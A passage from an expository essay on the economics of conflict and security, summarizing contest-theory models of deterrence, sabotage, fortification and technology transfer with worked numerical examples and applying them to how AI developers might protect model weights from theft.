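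If a fifth of output is contestable, deterring attack is the defender's best choice only when the unit cost of defense is no more than 56% of the attacker's unit cost. At equal unit costs, deterrence would take 17% of the budget and leave 83%. Tolerating some attack takes only about 6% and leaves the defender with 86% on average, even though the attacker wins the contestable fifth about 42% of the time.

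A defender also does better to tolerate an attacker with a very small budget than to deter it. Deterrence must make even the first unit of attack unprofitable, so it requires the same defense whatever the attacker's total budget, whereas the damage from a tolerated attack depends on that budget. With equal unit costs and all output contestable, the two options are equally good when the attacker has one eighth of the defender's budget, and tolerance is better below that. An AI developer may thus find it worthwhile to deter a well-funded state but tolerate occasional losses to small criminal groups, even if both are equally effective per unit of spending.

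A small fixed cost of attacking, however, makes deterrence much cheaper. Suppose that any attack, however small, costs the attacker an extra 0.05 through the risk of prosecution or retaliation. In the example with equal unit costs, the defense needed for deterrence falls from 0.5 to 0.34. The attacker's remaining gain becomes very small as defense approaches 0.5, so a modest penalty can replace the last part of the defense spending. Grossman thought fixed costs too uncommon to explain all secure property by themselves, but this calculation shows that they can greatly reduce the defense needed.

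These comparisons cover a single period. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Predation and Accumulation*, follow the choice between tolerance and deterrence across generations.

### How deterrence affects production

Having to defend output discourages production even when the defense deters every attack. Kolmar (2008), in *Perfectly Secure Property Rights and Production Inefficiencies in Tullock Contests*, studied a producer who first chooses output and defense and then faces a possible attacker. If defense is effective enough, the producer deters the attack and keeps everything. But the producer buys only enough defense to deter the attack, so each additional unit of output requires more defense to keep an attack from becoming worthwhile.

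In Chowdhury and Topolyan's model with equal unit costs, a defender that deters the attacker must match every unit of output with a unit of defense. If its budget doubles from 1 to 2, the output it keeps rises from 0.5 to 1, so half of the new resources go to security even though nothing is stolen. This implies that a leading AI developer needs more defense when a capability advance makes its models more valuable to thieves, so a security budget that deterred theft of last year's model may be too small for this year's.

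Kolmar finds that if the attacker moves first and is more effective than the defender, the producer makes nothing. Nobody spends anything on attack or defense, and property appears perfectly secure only because there is nothing to take. A lack of recorded attacks is therefore weak evidence of good security, since potential victims may have given up valuable work because they expect to lose it.

### Visibility and commitment

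Moving first helps the defender only if the attacker can observe the defense. Otherwise the attacker's effort does not respond to what the defender buys, and the defender gains nothing by spending more than 0.276 in the example. The outcome is then the same as with simultaneous choices.

The defender must also be unable to cut its defense later. Once an attacker has decided to stay away, the 0.5 units of defense use up resources that could have gone into production. A defender that could quietly convert them back would do so, and an attacker that expected this would not stay away. For the same reason, Chowdhury and Topolyan find no equilibrium without an attack when the two sides choose at once. If there were no attack, the defender would want to drop its defense, and the attacker would then want to strike. Garfinkel and Syropoulos report a similar result in *Self-enforcing peace agreements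 that preserve the status quo* (2021). When the sides choose their arms and whether to go to war at the same moment, no equilibrium in definite amounts has both sides armed and at peace.

Some of an AI developer's defenses meet these requirements better than others. A data center built without an outside network connection is expensive to change, and inspectors can confirm how it works. Staff vigilance and network monitoring are harder for outsiders to see and easier to cut when a product deadline approaches. Developers also have reason to hide the details of their defenses, because an intruder can use them to plan an attack. Secret defenses reduce the chance that an attack succeeds, but they do not discourage anyone from trying. Publishing the results of an outside test, without the methods, could preserve some of the deterrent effect.

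Making a commitment visible is sometimes unwise. In *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), aggression by one side makes the other more aggressive if conflict causes small losses and striking first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, it makes the other side less aggressive. The value of a strategic investment, such as a defense system, depends on which case applies.

The defender might prefer to let the attacker move first. Suppose a unit of defense costs 0.5, a unit of attack costs 1, and the defender's budget is 1. Deterrence leaves the defender with 0.67. But if the attacker first committed to an attack of 0.06 units, the defender would need to spend only 0.15 on defense and would expect to keep 0.71. The attacker would gain 0.09 instead of nothing. In Kolmar's model, both sides also prefer that the one less effective in the contest move first. If they can choose the order of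 moves, they choose this one, so fully secure property never emerges.

This arrangement works only if the attacker can credibly limit itself. A state might do that by keeping a small army, but a hacker who can return with more tools next week cannot credibly commit to such a limit. The result therefore gives an AI developer little reason to wait for the first intrusion.

### Fortified borders

Grossman (2004), in *Peace and War in Territorial Disputes*, asks why states that settle a dispute peacefully usually fortify the border anyway. In his model, two equal states contest a territory worth 100. A war works like the earlier contest over a fixed prize of 100, so each state expects a net payoff of 25. A peaceful division would give each 50, but only if neither expects the other to break its promise and attack.

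He distinguishes fortifications, which a state builds in advance, from forces that it raises to counterattack once attacked. If a unit of counterattack is at least 41% as effective as a unit of attack, the states can trust each other without fortifications. If it is less effective, fortifications can make the promises credible, provided that a unit of fortification is more than 34% as effective as a unit of attack. Below that, the states would have to spend as much on fortifications as on a war, and no peaceful settlement is both credible and preferable to fighting.

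If counterattack is useless and fortifications are half as effective as attack, each state spends about 17 on fortifications and ends up with 33, more than the 25 it would expect from war.

Defense this weak can keep the peace because the attacker also puts its own half of the territory at risk. If a state could attack without risking its own half, the other would need fortifications costing about 100, twice the value of the land they would protect, to make even the first unit of attack unprofitable. Defense is therefore much more expensive against a rival that risks nothing than against one that could suffer a comparable loss. A laggard that steals a leader's model weights is more like Chowdhury and Topolyan's attacker, whose own output is safe, than like Grossman's states, unless the leader or its government can threaten something the laggard values.

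Three of Grossman's extensions bear on whether defense can keep the peace in other contests:

- **Divisibility.** If half the territory is worth no more than a quarter of the whole, no division gives both states more than they expect from war. A technological lead may have this property if most of its value comes from being the only one to hold it.
- **Recurring war.** If the loser of a war can rearm and fight again, breaking a promise brings only a temporary prize and ends future cooperation. At an annual discount factor of 0.9, meaning that a payoff one year away counts for 90% of its value today, an unfortified border becomes possible if war could recur more often than about every four years.
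- **Obsolescence.** If a war would settle the matter for good, states must keep rebuilding fortifications that wear out. At the same discount factor, and even if a unit of fortification were almost as effective as a unit of attack, it would have to last about eight years for a fortified peace to be worthwhile.

The requirement that defenses last is hard to meet in computer security. A stone wall can remain useful for decades, but defenders have to update software continually as intruders change their methods. The eight-year figure depends on Grossman's simplified setting, in which both states know each other's capabilities and there are no surprise attacks. The cost of constant renewal would matter in more realistic settings too.

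Garfinkel and Syropoulos ask when two sides can do without arms. In their model, unarmed peace can survive if war is destructive, most output is secure and the two sides have fairly equal resources. The poorer side is more tempted to arm and attack, but a transfer from the richer side can sometimes remove the temptation. If war destroys nothing, unarmed peace is impossible, however small the share of output the sides can fight over. This result is discouraging for digital property, because copying a file damages neither the file nor its value to the thief.

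### The balance between offense and defense

Political scientists call the relative ease of attack and defense the offense-defense balance. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, define it as everything that affects an attacker's chance of success against a defender, other than the amount of arms. This includes technology, geography, military doctrine and nationalism. Better siege weapons, for example, shift the balance toward offense because they make walls less useful.

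An offensive advantage also worsens the security dilemma, in which one state's measures to protect itself make others less secure. The dilemma is most severe when the same weapons can be used to defend or attack, because a rival cannot tell which use a state intends. A wall is less threatening, although a strong one also gives a state less reason to fear retaliation if it attacks.

Fearon's *Arming and Arms Races* (2011) shows how the balance affects how many arms states need for peace. In the simplest version of his model, two states can each add one unit of arms per period, and an attack succeeds if the attacker has a certain multiple of the defender's arms. If both states care enough about the future and conquest is valuable enough, they build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other adds none.

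If an attacker needs three times the defender's arms to win, both sides can stop at one unit each, because a second unit would give only a two-to-one advantage. If the attacker needs twice as many, each side builds two units. At 1.5 times, each builds three, and at 1.1 times, each builds 11. If any lead were enough to win, they would never stop building. States may fight at the start if reaching a stable level would cost more than war.

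Poor monitoring has an effect similar to an offensive advantage. In the case where an attacker needs twice the defender's arms, if each side could add three units before the other noticed, the same arithmetic shows that the stable level would rise from 2 units to 4. Better information about what rivals are building can therefore replace some of the arms.

Bressler and colleagues agree that a growing offensive advantage makes peace more expensive and eventually impossible. But once war is unavoidable in their model, further offensive advantage makes the states better off, for two reasons. Additional arms matter most when attack and defense are evenly matched, so spending on arms falls as the advantage grows. Wars also become shorter and more decisive. The states' welfare is therefore highest when defense has a strong advantage, lowest in the middle, and somewhat higher again when offense is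 dominant.

They illustrate this with Japan, where warlords fought for more than a century until three leaders used new technology and military organization to unify the country around 1600. They see a similar pattern in China, which Qin Shi Huang conquered in nine years at the end of its Warring States period.

These cases show that unification followed improvements in offense, but not that the improvements made people better off overall, since both countries changed in many other ways. Bressler and colleagues urge caution, noting that leaders have often overestimated the power of attack and started wars they expected to be short but that lasted for years. The benefits of strong offense in their model also depend on the winner eliminating its rival, which ends the need for arms. Stealing a developer's model weights does not eliminate the developer, so both sides remain in the race and must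 keep paying for security. The theft would therefore not bring the gain from decisive victory that produces the upturn in the U.

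## Destroying a rival's work, and contests with several attackers or defenders

A thief profits from a successful attack even if the thief and the victim don't compete. A saboteur gets nothing from the destruction itself, so it profits only if weakening the victim improves its own position. A firm that disables its only competitor's factory can raise its prices, but it would gain nothing by disabling a factory in an unrelated industry.

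In Chowdhury and Topolyan's model of theft, the attacker's expected gain is the defender's output, R₁ − dD, multiplied by the attack's chance of success, A/(A + D). If a successful attack destroyed the output instead of capturing it, the attacker would bear the cost of attacking and gain nothing. It would therefore not attack, and the defender would need no defense.

To turn this into a model of sabotage in a race, let λ be the share of the victim's loss that the attacker gains through its improved position. The attacker's expected payoff is then

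(R₂ − aA) + λ(R₁ − dD) × A/(A + D)

At λ = 1 a saboteur has the same incentive as a thief, and at λ = 0 it has none. The defense needed for deterrence becomes λR₁/(a + λd). With a budget of 1 and unit costs of 1, deterring a thief takes 0.5 units of defense, while deterring a saboteur with λ = 0.25 takes 0.2. The defender would lose everything in a successful attack by either one, so the defense needed depends on what the attacker stands to gain, not on how much damage it could do.

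### Why sabotage fades as rivals multiply

The value of λ depends on how many others are in the race. In *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, Konrad (2000) studied lobbyists who can improve their own performance or reduce that of particular rivals. Sabotaging one rival also helps that rival's other competitors. The saboteur makes all the effort but gets only part of the benefit, and Konrad concludes that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon.

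In a contest for a prize of 100, under the ratio form with m = 1, all contestants make the same effort, and one of them can pay 5 to halve one rival's performance. With two contestants, this raises the saboteur's chance of winning from 50% to 67%, which is worth 16.7. With five, it raises the chance from 20% to 22%, which is worth 2.2, less than the 5 paid. The victim in the five-way contest loses 8.9, and the saboteur and the three bystanders each gain a quarter of that, so λ is 1/4. With n equal contestants, λ is 1/(n − 1).

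Sabotage also falls as the number of contestants rises in equilibrium, when everyone chooses both kinds of effort at once. Suppose that a contestant with own effort x performs at x/(1 + 0.1S) if its rivals direct S units of sabotage at it, and that each unit of either effort costs 1. Two contestants then spend 25 each on their own performance and 15 each on sabotage. With three contestants, each spends only about 1 on sabotage, and with four or more, nobody spends anything on it. With n contestants, the first unit of sabotage is worth 10/n², which is 2.5 for two contestants and 0.4 for five.

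Sabotage is very wasteful when it occurs. Konrad found that sabotage may increase both ordinary lobbying and the share of the prize that contestants use up competing for it. In the example with two contestants, each side's ordinary effort stays at 25, but total spending rises from 50 to 80, and each side nets 10 instead of 25.

Theft does not fade in the same way. Consider a leader with a performance of 40 and four laggards with 10 each. One laggard either halves the leader's performance or copies the leader's technology and reaches 40 itself. Their chances of winning are:

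| | Before the attack | After sabotage | After copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 50% | 33% | 36% |
| Attacking laggard | 12.5% | 17% | 36% |
| Each other laggard | 12.5% | 17% | 9% |

Sabotage and copying hurt the leader about equally, but copying brings the attacker almost six times as much. The other laggards gain from sabotage and lose from copying, so they have some reason to help the leader prevent copying but none to help it prevent sabotage. If sabotage costs 5, no laggard would pay for it alone, since each gains only 4.2. The four together gain 16.7, so a coalition that shared the cost would go ahead, as would a single laggard with the combined strength of all four.

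Sabotage also remains attractive if one operation can hit many rivals. In the contest among five equals, halving the performance of all four rivals at once is worth 13.3 to the saboteur. Similarly, if an AI developer could disrupt a chip supplier that all its competitors relied on but it did not, no competitor would escape the damage and benefit from the others' losses.

These calculations leave out punishment. Including it would make the number of rivals matter more, because the saboteur alone bears the penalty but shares the benefits with the other rivals. An expected penalty of 2.2 would remove the gain from sabotaging one of four equal rivals, but with a single rival the penalty would have to be 16.7. Two states that threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects are close to the two-contestant case, where the temptation to sabotage is greatest.

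### When an attack damages what the attacker wants

Many attacks both take and destroy. For example, an army that shells a city before occupying it captures a less valuable city. Betto and Thomas (2023), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, model this as an all-pay auction, a contest in which the side with more effort always wins and neither side recovers its effort. This is the limit of the ratio form as m grows without bound. The "spillover" is the effect of one side's effort on the value of the prize.

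In their model of war, an attacker and a defender contest a territory worth V. Each unit of attack costs the attacker cₐ and reduces the territory's value by δ, so if the attacker's effort is A, the winner gets V − δA. Defense does no damage. A side that knew its rival's effort would either go slightly above it or give up, so no fixed pair of efforts is an equilibrium. Instead, each side chooses its effort at random from a range.

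With V = 100 and a cost of 1 for each unit of attack or defense, their solution gives:

| Damage per unit of attack (δ) | Attack succeeds | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 19 |
| 1 | 31% | 31 |
| 2 | 23% | 45 |

The defender does better when attacks are more destructive. At δ = 1, an effort of 50 would cost the attacker 50 and leave a territory worth 50, so the attacker never exerts more than that. If attacks did no damage, it would exert up to 100. The defender can therefore guarantee a win with an effort of 50, and the attacker often makes no effort. Betto and Thomas offer this as an alternative to the usual explanations of why defense is easier, such as the attacker's long supply lines.

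The attacker's expected payoff is zero in every row. Betto and Thomas infer that any fixed cost of taking part would discourage aggression if it fell on the aggressor. Their analysis would not change if the defender could also damage the attacker during the fight. They assume that both sides know the value of the territory, the costs and the damage. An attacker that overestimated the territory's value could still attack too often.

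Being able to damage a prize's value to a rival can also make up for having higher costs. In another of their examples, each side's effort reduces what the prize is worth to the other. When this effect is large enough, only the side with higher costs expects a profit. Additional effort is cheaper for that side at high levels of effort, where it also does the most damage, so its rival competes less.

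The defender's advantage depends on the attacker wanting the prize intact. A pure saboteur in a race attacks to cause damage, so the defender has no such advantage. The defender also has none against someone who copies model weights, because δ is then close to zero. The advantage is more relevant to a data center, which an attacker might wreck while trying to seize it.

### Competing not to be the weakest target

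An attacker with several possible victims will look for the best one, so a defender can protect itself by diverting the attacker to another victim. Bose and Konrad (2020), in *Devil take the hindmost*, studied contests between several attackers and several defenders. According to Chowdhury and Topolyan's summary, defenders compete to avoid becoming a weak target only if attackers can observe their defenses.

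A small example shows how much the competition can cost. Two defenders each own something worth 100. An attacker with 10 units of attack will strike one of them and succeed with probability 10/(10 + D), where D is the target's defense.

If defenses are hidden, the attacker picks a target at random. Each defender spends 12.4, the attack succeeds 45% of the time, and each defender ends up with 65 on average.

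If defenses are visible, the attacker picks the weaker target. A defender that spends slightly more than the other escapes entirely, so each wants to outspend the other and no fixed amount is an equilibrium. In equilibrium, each defender instead randomizes its spending between 21.6 and 53.2, with an average of 42.7. The attack now succeeds only 21% of the time, but each defender ends up with just 47, because the additional spending costs more than the thefts it prevents.

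*Defense Against An Opportunistic Challenger* (2015) analyzes a similar contest, in which a challenger sees two defenses before choosing which to attack. The defenders are again effectively in an all-pay auction, which uses up most of the value they are protecting. A protective alliance raises their expected profits even though it cuts total defense and makes a successful attack more likely. In the example above, an alliance would have both defenders spend 12.4, the same as when defenses are hidden.

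The attacker in this example always strikes someone and never faces punishment, so more defense can redirect the attack but cannot prevent it. This is why the result differs from the earlier finding that a single defender benefits from visible defenses. If the attacker would give up once both targets were strong enough, visible defense could protect both. AI developers that publish the results of security tests could therefore deter attackers who are willing to give up, but also start a wasteful competition to divert determined attackers to one another.

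A defender with more to lose can also be the preferred target even if it is better protected than others. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), an analysis of AI and cybersecurity, assumes that the attacker chooses the target with the highest expected value, which need not be the most vulnerable. A bank worth 100 with a 20% chance of a successful attack has an expected value of 20, so it is a better target than a shop worth 20 with a 60% chance, which has an expected value of 12. If a leading AI developer's model is worth twice as much to a thief as the runner-up's, the runner-up is the better target only if the chance of stealing the leader's model is less than half the chance of stealing the runner-up's.

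*The Adversarial Discount* concludes that each defender spends too much on its own protection, because part of the benefit comes from making other defenders worse off. It also argues that organizations put too little into comparing the warning signs they each see, even though doing so could reveal a coordinated campaign. The second claim has weaker support because it rests on an analogy with a single defender, not on a solved model of several organizations.

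### When one defender's loss harms the others

The argument that defenders spend too much is weaker if a successful attack on one also hurts the others, as when an intruder uses one company's network to enter another's. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) models both this contagion and the tendency of strong defenses to push attacks onto other defenders. When defenders depend little on one another, dividing a system among more of them, each acting separately, increases overspending. When they depend heavily on one another, a moderate number of defenders spend far too little, though a very large number can come close to the best outcome. Part of the analysis uses real power grids.

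AI developers can share a loss even if their networks are not connected. If the leader and the runner-up have similar models, a laggard that steals either one catches up with both. Diverting the thief to the runner-up therefore does little to preserve the leader's advantage over the laggard.

We can model this by changing one assumption in the visible-defense example, so that both defenders lose 100 if the attacker steals from either one. The attacker still goes for the weaker defender, so neither gains by being stronger than the other. Any equal level of defense from 0 to 21.6 is now an equilibrium, and 21.6 is the best of these for both. The danger is now that each defender settles for too little because the other has, rather than that they race to outspend each other. A leader in this position may get more from helping the runner-up improve its security than from spending the same money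 on its own security.

### Retaliation against an unknown attacker

A defender can also discourage attacks by threatening to retaliate, but it may not know whom to punish when there are several possible attackers. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender that receives uncertain evidence about who attacked it and wants to retaliate only against the guilty party.

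They find that aggression by one attacker encourages the others. If two states are equally likely to attack and there is no other evidence about who carried out an attack, each has a 50% chance of being responsible. If the first state becomes three times as likely to attack as the second, the chance that the second was responsible falls to 25%. The second state then faces less risk of retaliation, so it has more reason to attack. Its greater likelihood of attacking makes the first state less suspect than it would otherwise be.

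In their 2019 draft of the paper, they show that some improvements in attribution lead to more attacks. This can happen if a defender starts to detect intrusions it used to miss but has trouble tracing them. Suppose that certain traces used to point clearly to one state, and that the newly detected intrusions by other states leave similar traces. The defender becomes less sure who is responsible and may stop retaliating when it finds such traces, so the first state can attack more safely than before.

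## How insecurity changes investment and innovation

When contestants meet repeatedly, what each side keeps from one round becomes its budget for the next, so security and growth affect each other. *The Paradox of Civilization* (Dal Bó, Hernández and Mazzuca, 2015) describes a trap that early states had to escape, in which prosperity attracts predation and insecurity discourages the investments that create prosperity.

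Gonzalez's growth model in *The use of coercion in society* shows how large the second effect can be. In each period, people divide their resources between consumption, productive investment, defense and attack. The economy's growth factor is the product of the discount factor, the share of output that owners keep, and the output per unit invested. If the discount factor is 0.8 and each unit invested yields 1.6, a fully secure economy grows by 28% per period. If everyone instead loses a fifth of their output to others and captures the same amount in return, nobody loses on balance. But people invest less because they expect to keep only 80% of what their investment yields, and growth falls to 2.4% per period. After ten periods, the secure economy is almost 12 times its original size, compared with 1.3 times for the insecure one.

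Gonzalez also shows that better defense can speed up growth and still leave everyone worse off, because a growing economy gives people more to fight over. This seems to require extreme parameter values. At m = 1 and a discount factor of 0.88, raising the share that owners keep from 62% to 72% lowers lifetime welfare, but people in that economy consume only 4% of output even before the change. At a discount factor of 0.87, the same change raises welfare.

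Insecurity also changes what people work on. In another of his models, people choose between two sectors, and between producing and stealing within each. Thieves enter the more productive sector until the return from stealing is the same in both. If defense and attack are equally effective and one sector is 50% more productive, producers there keep 51% of their output, compared with 68% in the other sector. An AI developer may have a similar reason to favor a less valuable project whose results are harder to steal.

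### Tolerating a thief who gets richer

Grossman and Kim model two dynasties, a prey and a potential predator. Each generation divides its inherited wealth among consumption, productive capital and either fortifications (for the prey) or offensive weapons (for the predator). Predation destroys some wealth and transfers some.

A prey that is much richer than the predator tolerates the losses. But the loot adds to what the predator's heirs inherit, so the gap in wealth narrows. The prey's property becomes less secure, and its wealth grows more slowly. Eventually a generation of the prey finds its property so insecure that it prefers to pay for deterrence.

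Repeating the earlier one-period model of theft over generations gives the same sequence. Suppose the prey starts with 100 and the predator with 1, unit costs are equal, all of the prey's output is contestable, and the prey moves first. What each side has at the end of a generation grows by a factor of 2.5 before its heirs receive it, and each generation considers only its own payoff.

| Generation | Prey's wealth | Predator's wealth | Prey's choice | Share of output the prey keeps | Growth of the prey's wealth |
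|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | Tolerates | 90% | 105% |
| 2 | 205 | 23 | Tolerates | 68% | 30% |
| 3 | 266 | 123 | Deters | 100% | 25% |

The third generation is perfectly secure but grows more slowly than the other two because it spends half its wealth on defense. In Grossman and Kim's model too, generations that deter predation accumulate capital more slowly than earlier generations that tolerated it. Security and accumulation move together only while the prey tolerates attack. Someone who compared secure and insecure owners without knowing this history could wrongly conclude that security causes slow growth.

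Whether the first generation was wrong to tolerate the predator depends on what the prey values. After three generations, the prey has 333 and the predator has 307. If the prey had deterred the predator from the start, it would have 195 and the predator would have 16. A farmer would prefer the first outcome, but a developer whose revenue depends on being well ahead of the predator might prefer the second.

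A third contestant complicates that choice. If it started with 20 and faced no thieves, it would have 312 after three generations. A prey that always spent resources on deterrence would have only 195, while one that tolerated theft at first would have 333. A leader that deters theft can therefore stay ahead of the thief but fall behind another contestant.

### Refusing a free technology

*Public Provision of Security in an Insecure Property Rights Environment* (Basu and Bhattacharya, 2011) cites an account of fishermen in Congo who refused a new kind of net, even though it was free. *Insecure Property and Technological Backwardness* (Gonzalez, 2005) offers an explanation for such refusals: using a better technology can weaken a contestant's position in the fight over the output.

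In his model, two sides first choose their production technologies. Each then divides its initial wealth between consuming now, investing and arming. The initial wealth is secure, but later output goes into a common pool that the sides divide according to their arms.

Suppose each side starts with 100, m = 1, and both care equally about consumption now and later. The old technology yields 1 unit of output for each unit invested, and a new one, which is free, yields 1.5. Basu and Bhattacharya's solution of the model gives these results:

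| Who adopts the new technology | Consumption now | Consumption later |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 50 each | 25 each |
| One side only | Adopter 42, other side 63 | Adopter 28, other side 34 |
| Both sides | 50 each | 37.5 each |

A side that adopts the new technology alone raises its investment from 25 to 35, since investing now yields more. In response, its rival cuts investment from 25 to 9, consumes more immediately, and buys a few more arms to claim the adopter's output. With the logarithmic preferences in the model, the adopter is as badly off as if it had lost 3% of its consumption in both periods. If the rival has already adopted, keeping the old technology is worth 7% more consumption than adopting. Each side therefore keeps the old technology whatever the other does, and both forgo an improvement worth 22%.

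In the one-period model, the productivity penalty gave a better producer a smaller share, but that producer still gained overall. The effect here goes further because the rival can safely consume its own wealth now and live off the adopter's investment later.

Gonzalez finds that both sides choose the worst available technology when m = 1, and that other outcomes become possible when m is lower. Even as m approaches zero and the sides spend almost nothing on predation, they still choose technology inefficiently. As in Kolmar's model, the sides can therefore be at peace because there is little worth taking.

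The refusal depends on the rival seeing the technology choice before it decides how much to invest and arm. If the rival's decisions were already fixed, the new technology would give the adopter more output, so a developer that can adopt a technique secretly has no such reason to refuse it. The refusal also depends on the technology helping with production but not with fighting, which is doubtful for AI.

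The result also depends on how much output is contestable. If 10% of output in the example is safe, one side adopts and the other still refuses. If 80% is safe, both adopt, and a side that adopts alone consumes 19% more. Both sides therefore refuse only when almost all output can be captured, which is not true of an AI developer.

Finally, the model includes no penalty for keeping the old technology. Suppose instead that outsiders keep improving, so that a side with the old technology loses some fraction of its consumption in both periods. In the example, a 7% loss is enough to make adoption the better choice whatever the rival does. Competition among AI developers probably imposes a larger loss on a company that declines a major advance, so the argument is little reason for a leader to slow its own research. It is a better reason to protect the results, because the insecurity that could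 make adoption unattractive also reduces what the adopter earns.

Basu and Bhattacharya add a government that taxes both sides to pay for a guard, who makes each side's arms less effective. Both sides may then adopt the best technology. Basu and Bhattacharya also find that making property more secure does not always raise total welfare, even when it raises growth.

### When a leader shares its technology

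A technology leader may instead have to decide whether to let a rival use its existing technology. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*, model this decision as a two-stage game between two countries. In the first stage, the leader says whether it will share its technology and the laggard says whether it would accept, and the transfer happens only if both agree. In the second stage, the countries simultaneously divide their resources between guns and butter.

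The technology is dual-use, meaning that it makes a country equally better at producing guns and butter. With probability σ, peace prevails and each country keeps its own output. Otherwise, all output goes into a common pool, which the countries divide in proportion to their guns. Each country's expected payoff is therefore

σ × (own output) + (1 − σ) × (own share of guns) × (combined output)

Camacho and colleagues call σ the security of output. Because the countries are risk-neutral, σ can also be the share of output that is safe when conflict is certain. A σ of 0.8 then means that one fifth of output is contestable.

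If the countries have equal resources, the laggard puts all its resources into guns when its technology is below (1 − σ)/(3 + σ) of the leader's. This threshold is one third at σ = 0 and one seventh at σ = 0.5. Below it, a small improvement in the laggard's technology only gives the laggard more guns. Above it, the laggard also produces butter, and the leader gains from the larger pool.

The leader's payoff is therefore V-shaped, falling and then rising as the laggard's technology improves. If the leader's technology lets it produce 100 units and σ is 0, it expects 64 units when the laggard's technology is at 5, 33 when the laggard is at 33, and 50 when the two are equal. A leader facing a laggard at 5 refuses to share its technology, since even a complete transfer would lower its expected payoff by 14 units. A leader facing a laggard at 33 shares, because the laggard is already strong enough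 to do the most harm and sharing would make it a better producer.

The laggard may not be able to use everything it receives. The table shows the level of the laggard's technology, as a percentage of the leader's, below which the leader refuses.

| Security of output (σ) | Laggard can match the leader's technology | Laggard can reach half the leader's level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refuses below 12.5% | Refuses below 26% |
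| 0.5 | Refuses below 5.1% | Refuses below 9.4% |
| 0.8 | Refuses below 1.8% | Refuses below 3.3% |

At σ = 0, a leader never shares technology with a laggard that could reach only a third of the leader's level, or with one that has less than a third of the leader's resources. Camacho and colleagues call the result a low-technology trap, in which rivals most want to withhold better technology from the countries that need it most.

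The trap wastes output. In the example with the laggard at 5, a complete transfer would raise the laggard's expected payoff from 18 to 50, a gain more than twice the leader's loss. The laggard could promise to compensate the leader, but the technology would also give it the means to break that promise.

Better security would help the leader here but hurt the laggard. If σ rose from 0 to 0.5 with the laggard still at 5, the leader's payoff would rise from 64 to 75 and the laggard's would fall from 18 to 14. A laggard that gets most of its income from predation therefore has reason to resist an agreement that makes output safer, even though the two countries' combined payoff would rise.

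### When the laggard declines

The laggard always accepts a dual-use technology that it can use. *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, found that the laggard may refuse a technology that improves only civilian production, even though the leader is happy to offer it. Both react this way because a laggard that is better at making butter gives up more butter for each gun, and so arms less.

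Suppose both countries have 100 units of resources, σ is 0.5, and a gun takes the same amount of resources to make in each country. The leader turns each unit of resources into 4 units of butter, while the laggard gets only 0.1. The laggard makes 84 guns, the leader makes 4, and the laggard expects to end up with 185 units of butter. If a transfer raised the laggard's butter productivity to 1, the laggard would cut its guns to 43 and the leader would increase its own to 15. The leader's expected butter would rise from 201 units to 221, but the laggard's would fall to 175, so the laggard would decline the transfer. It would accept a transfer that raised its productivity to 4, because it would then expect 300 units.

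As with a dual-use technology, the transfer fails when the gap between leader and laggard is large and the laggard can absorb little of the technology. AI fits the dual-use case better, so a leader refusing to share is a more realistic worry than a laggard refusing to accept.

### Evidence from patents

Camacho and colleagues tested their predictions on patents that inventors in one country obtained in another between 1995 and 2018, using sanctions as a sign of possible conflict. Sanctions had no clear effect on patent flows overall. But when there were sanctions between a leader and a laggard, a 10% larger gap in patents was associated with about 1% fewer patents flowing to the laggard, and a laggard with 10% more patents of its own received about 2% more.

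Both results have the predicted sign, and the result for the gap held under several definitions of leader and laggard. But they are weak evidence for the mechanism. Inventors patent abroad to protect their sales, so a low count may mean that they see no market there, not that anyone has refused to share technology. Patent counts are also used to measure the gap and the laggard's ability to absorb technology, as well as the outcome. And a sanction may itself be a refusal to share technology, rather than a sign of the conflict that motivates the refusal.

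### Refusal in a moving race

The leader in this model does not value being ahead. It would be indifferent to sharing everything for free if peace were certain. A company whose profits depend on having the best AI model would lose from a transfer even then, so it would refuse more often than the table suggests.

Refusal also works only if it keeps the laggard far behind. If the laggard can reach a third of the leader's level alone or with another supplier's help, the leader gets 33 units at σ = 0, less than the 50 it would have had from sharing. The laggard may also steal or distill what the leader withholds, in which case refusal without good defense only delays the transfer.

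By the same equations, a leader facing a laggard above the threshold keeps a fraction 1 − ¾(1 − σ) of each unit it adds to its own potential output. That fraction is 25% at σ = 0 and 85% at σ = 0.8. So when a capable rival is close behind, security competes with further progress for resources but also raises the return on it. Against a laggard at 5, the leader keeps 78% even at σ = 0, because such a weak rival can take little of the gain.

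### Preparing for a conflict that may never come

The choice between growth and arms is harder when it is uncertain whether conflict will break out. *Prudence versus predation and the gains from trade* (Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin, 2022) models two countries at peace that divide their current income between consumption, saving and arms. Saving creates future output. Arms matter only if conflict breaks out later, in which case they determine how the countries divide their combined output.

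Suppose the larger country has an income of 160 and the smaller one 40, m = 1, and both value future consumption as much as present consumption. The model's equations give the following shares of income:

| Chance of conflict | Country | Consumption | Saving | Arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Both | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 50% | Larger | 48% | 44% | 8% |
| 50% | Smaller | 53% | 30% | 17% |
| 90% | Larger | 44% | 42% | 14% |
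| 90% | Smaller | 58% | 8% | 33% |

The smaller country arms more heavily for its size because most of what the two would fight over belongs to its rival. Garfinkel and colleagues describe it as preying on the larger country's prudence. As conflict becomes more likely, the smaller country saves very little, while the larger country's saving falls only slightly.

A larger country can be unwilling to trade with a smaller rival. Trade raises both incomes, but it raises the smaller country's by a larger percentage, and a very small country puts much more of its gain into arms than into saving. In a calculation that assumes a 90% chance of conflict and traded goods that are fairly close substitutes, a country four times as large as its rival still prefers to trade, but one ten times as large does not. A developer deciding whether to sell a rival access to its models faces a similar problem if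 the rival would use the income or capability for attack.

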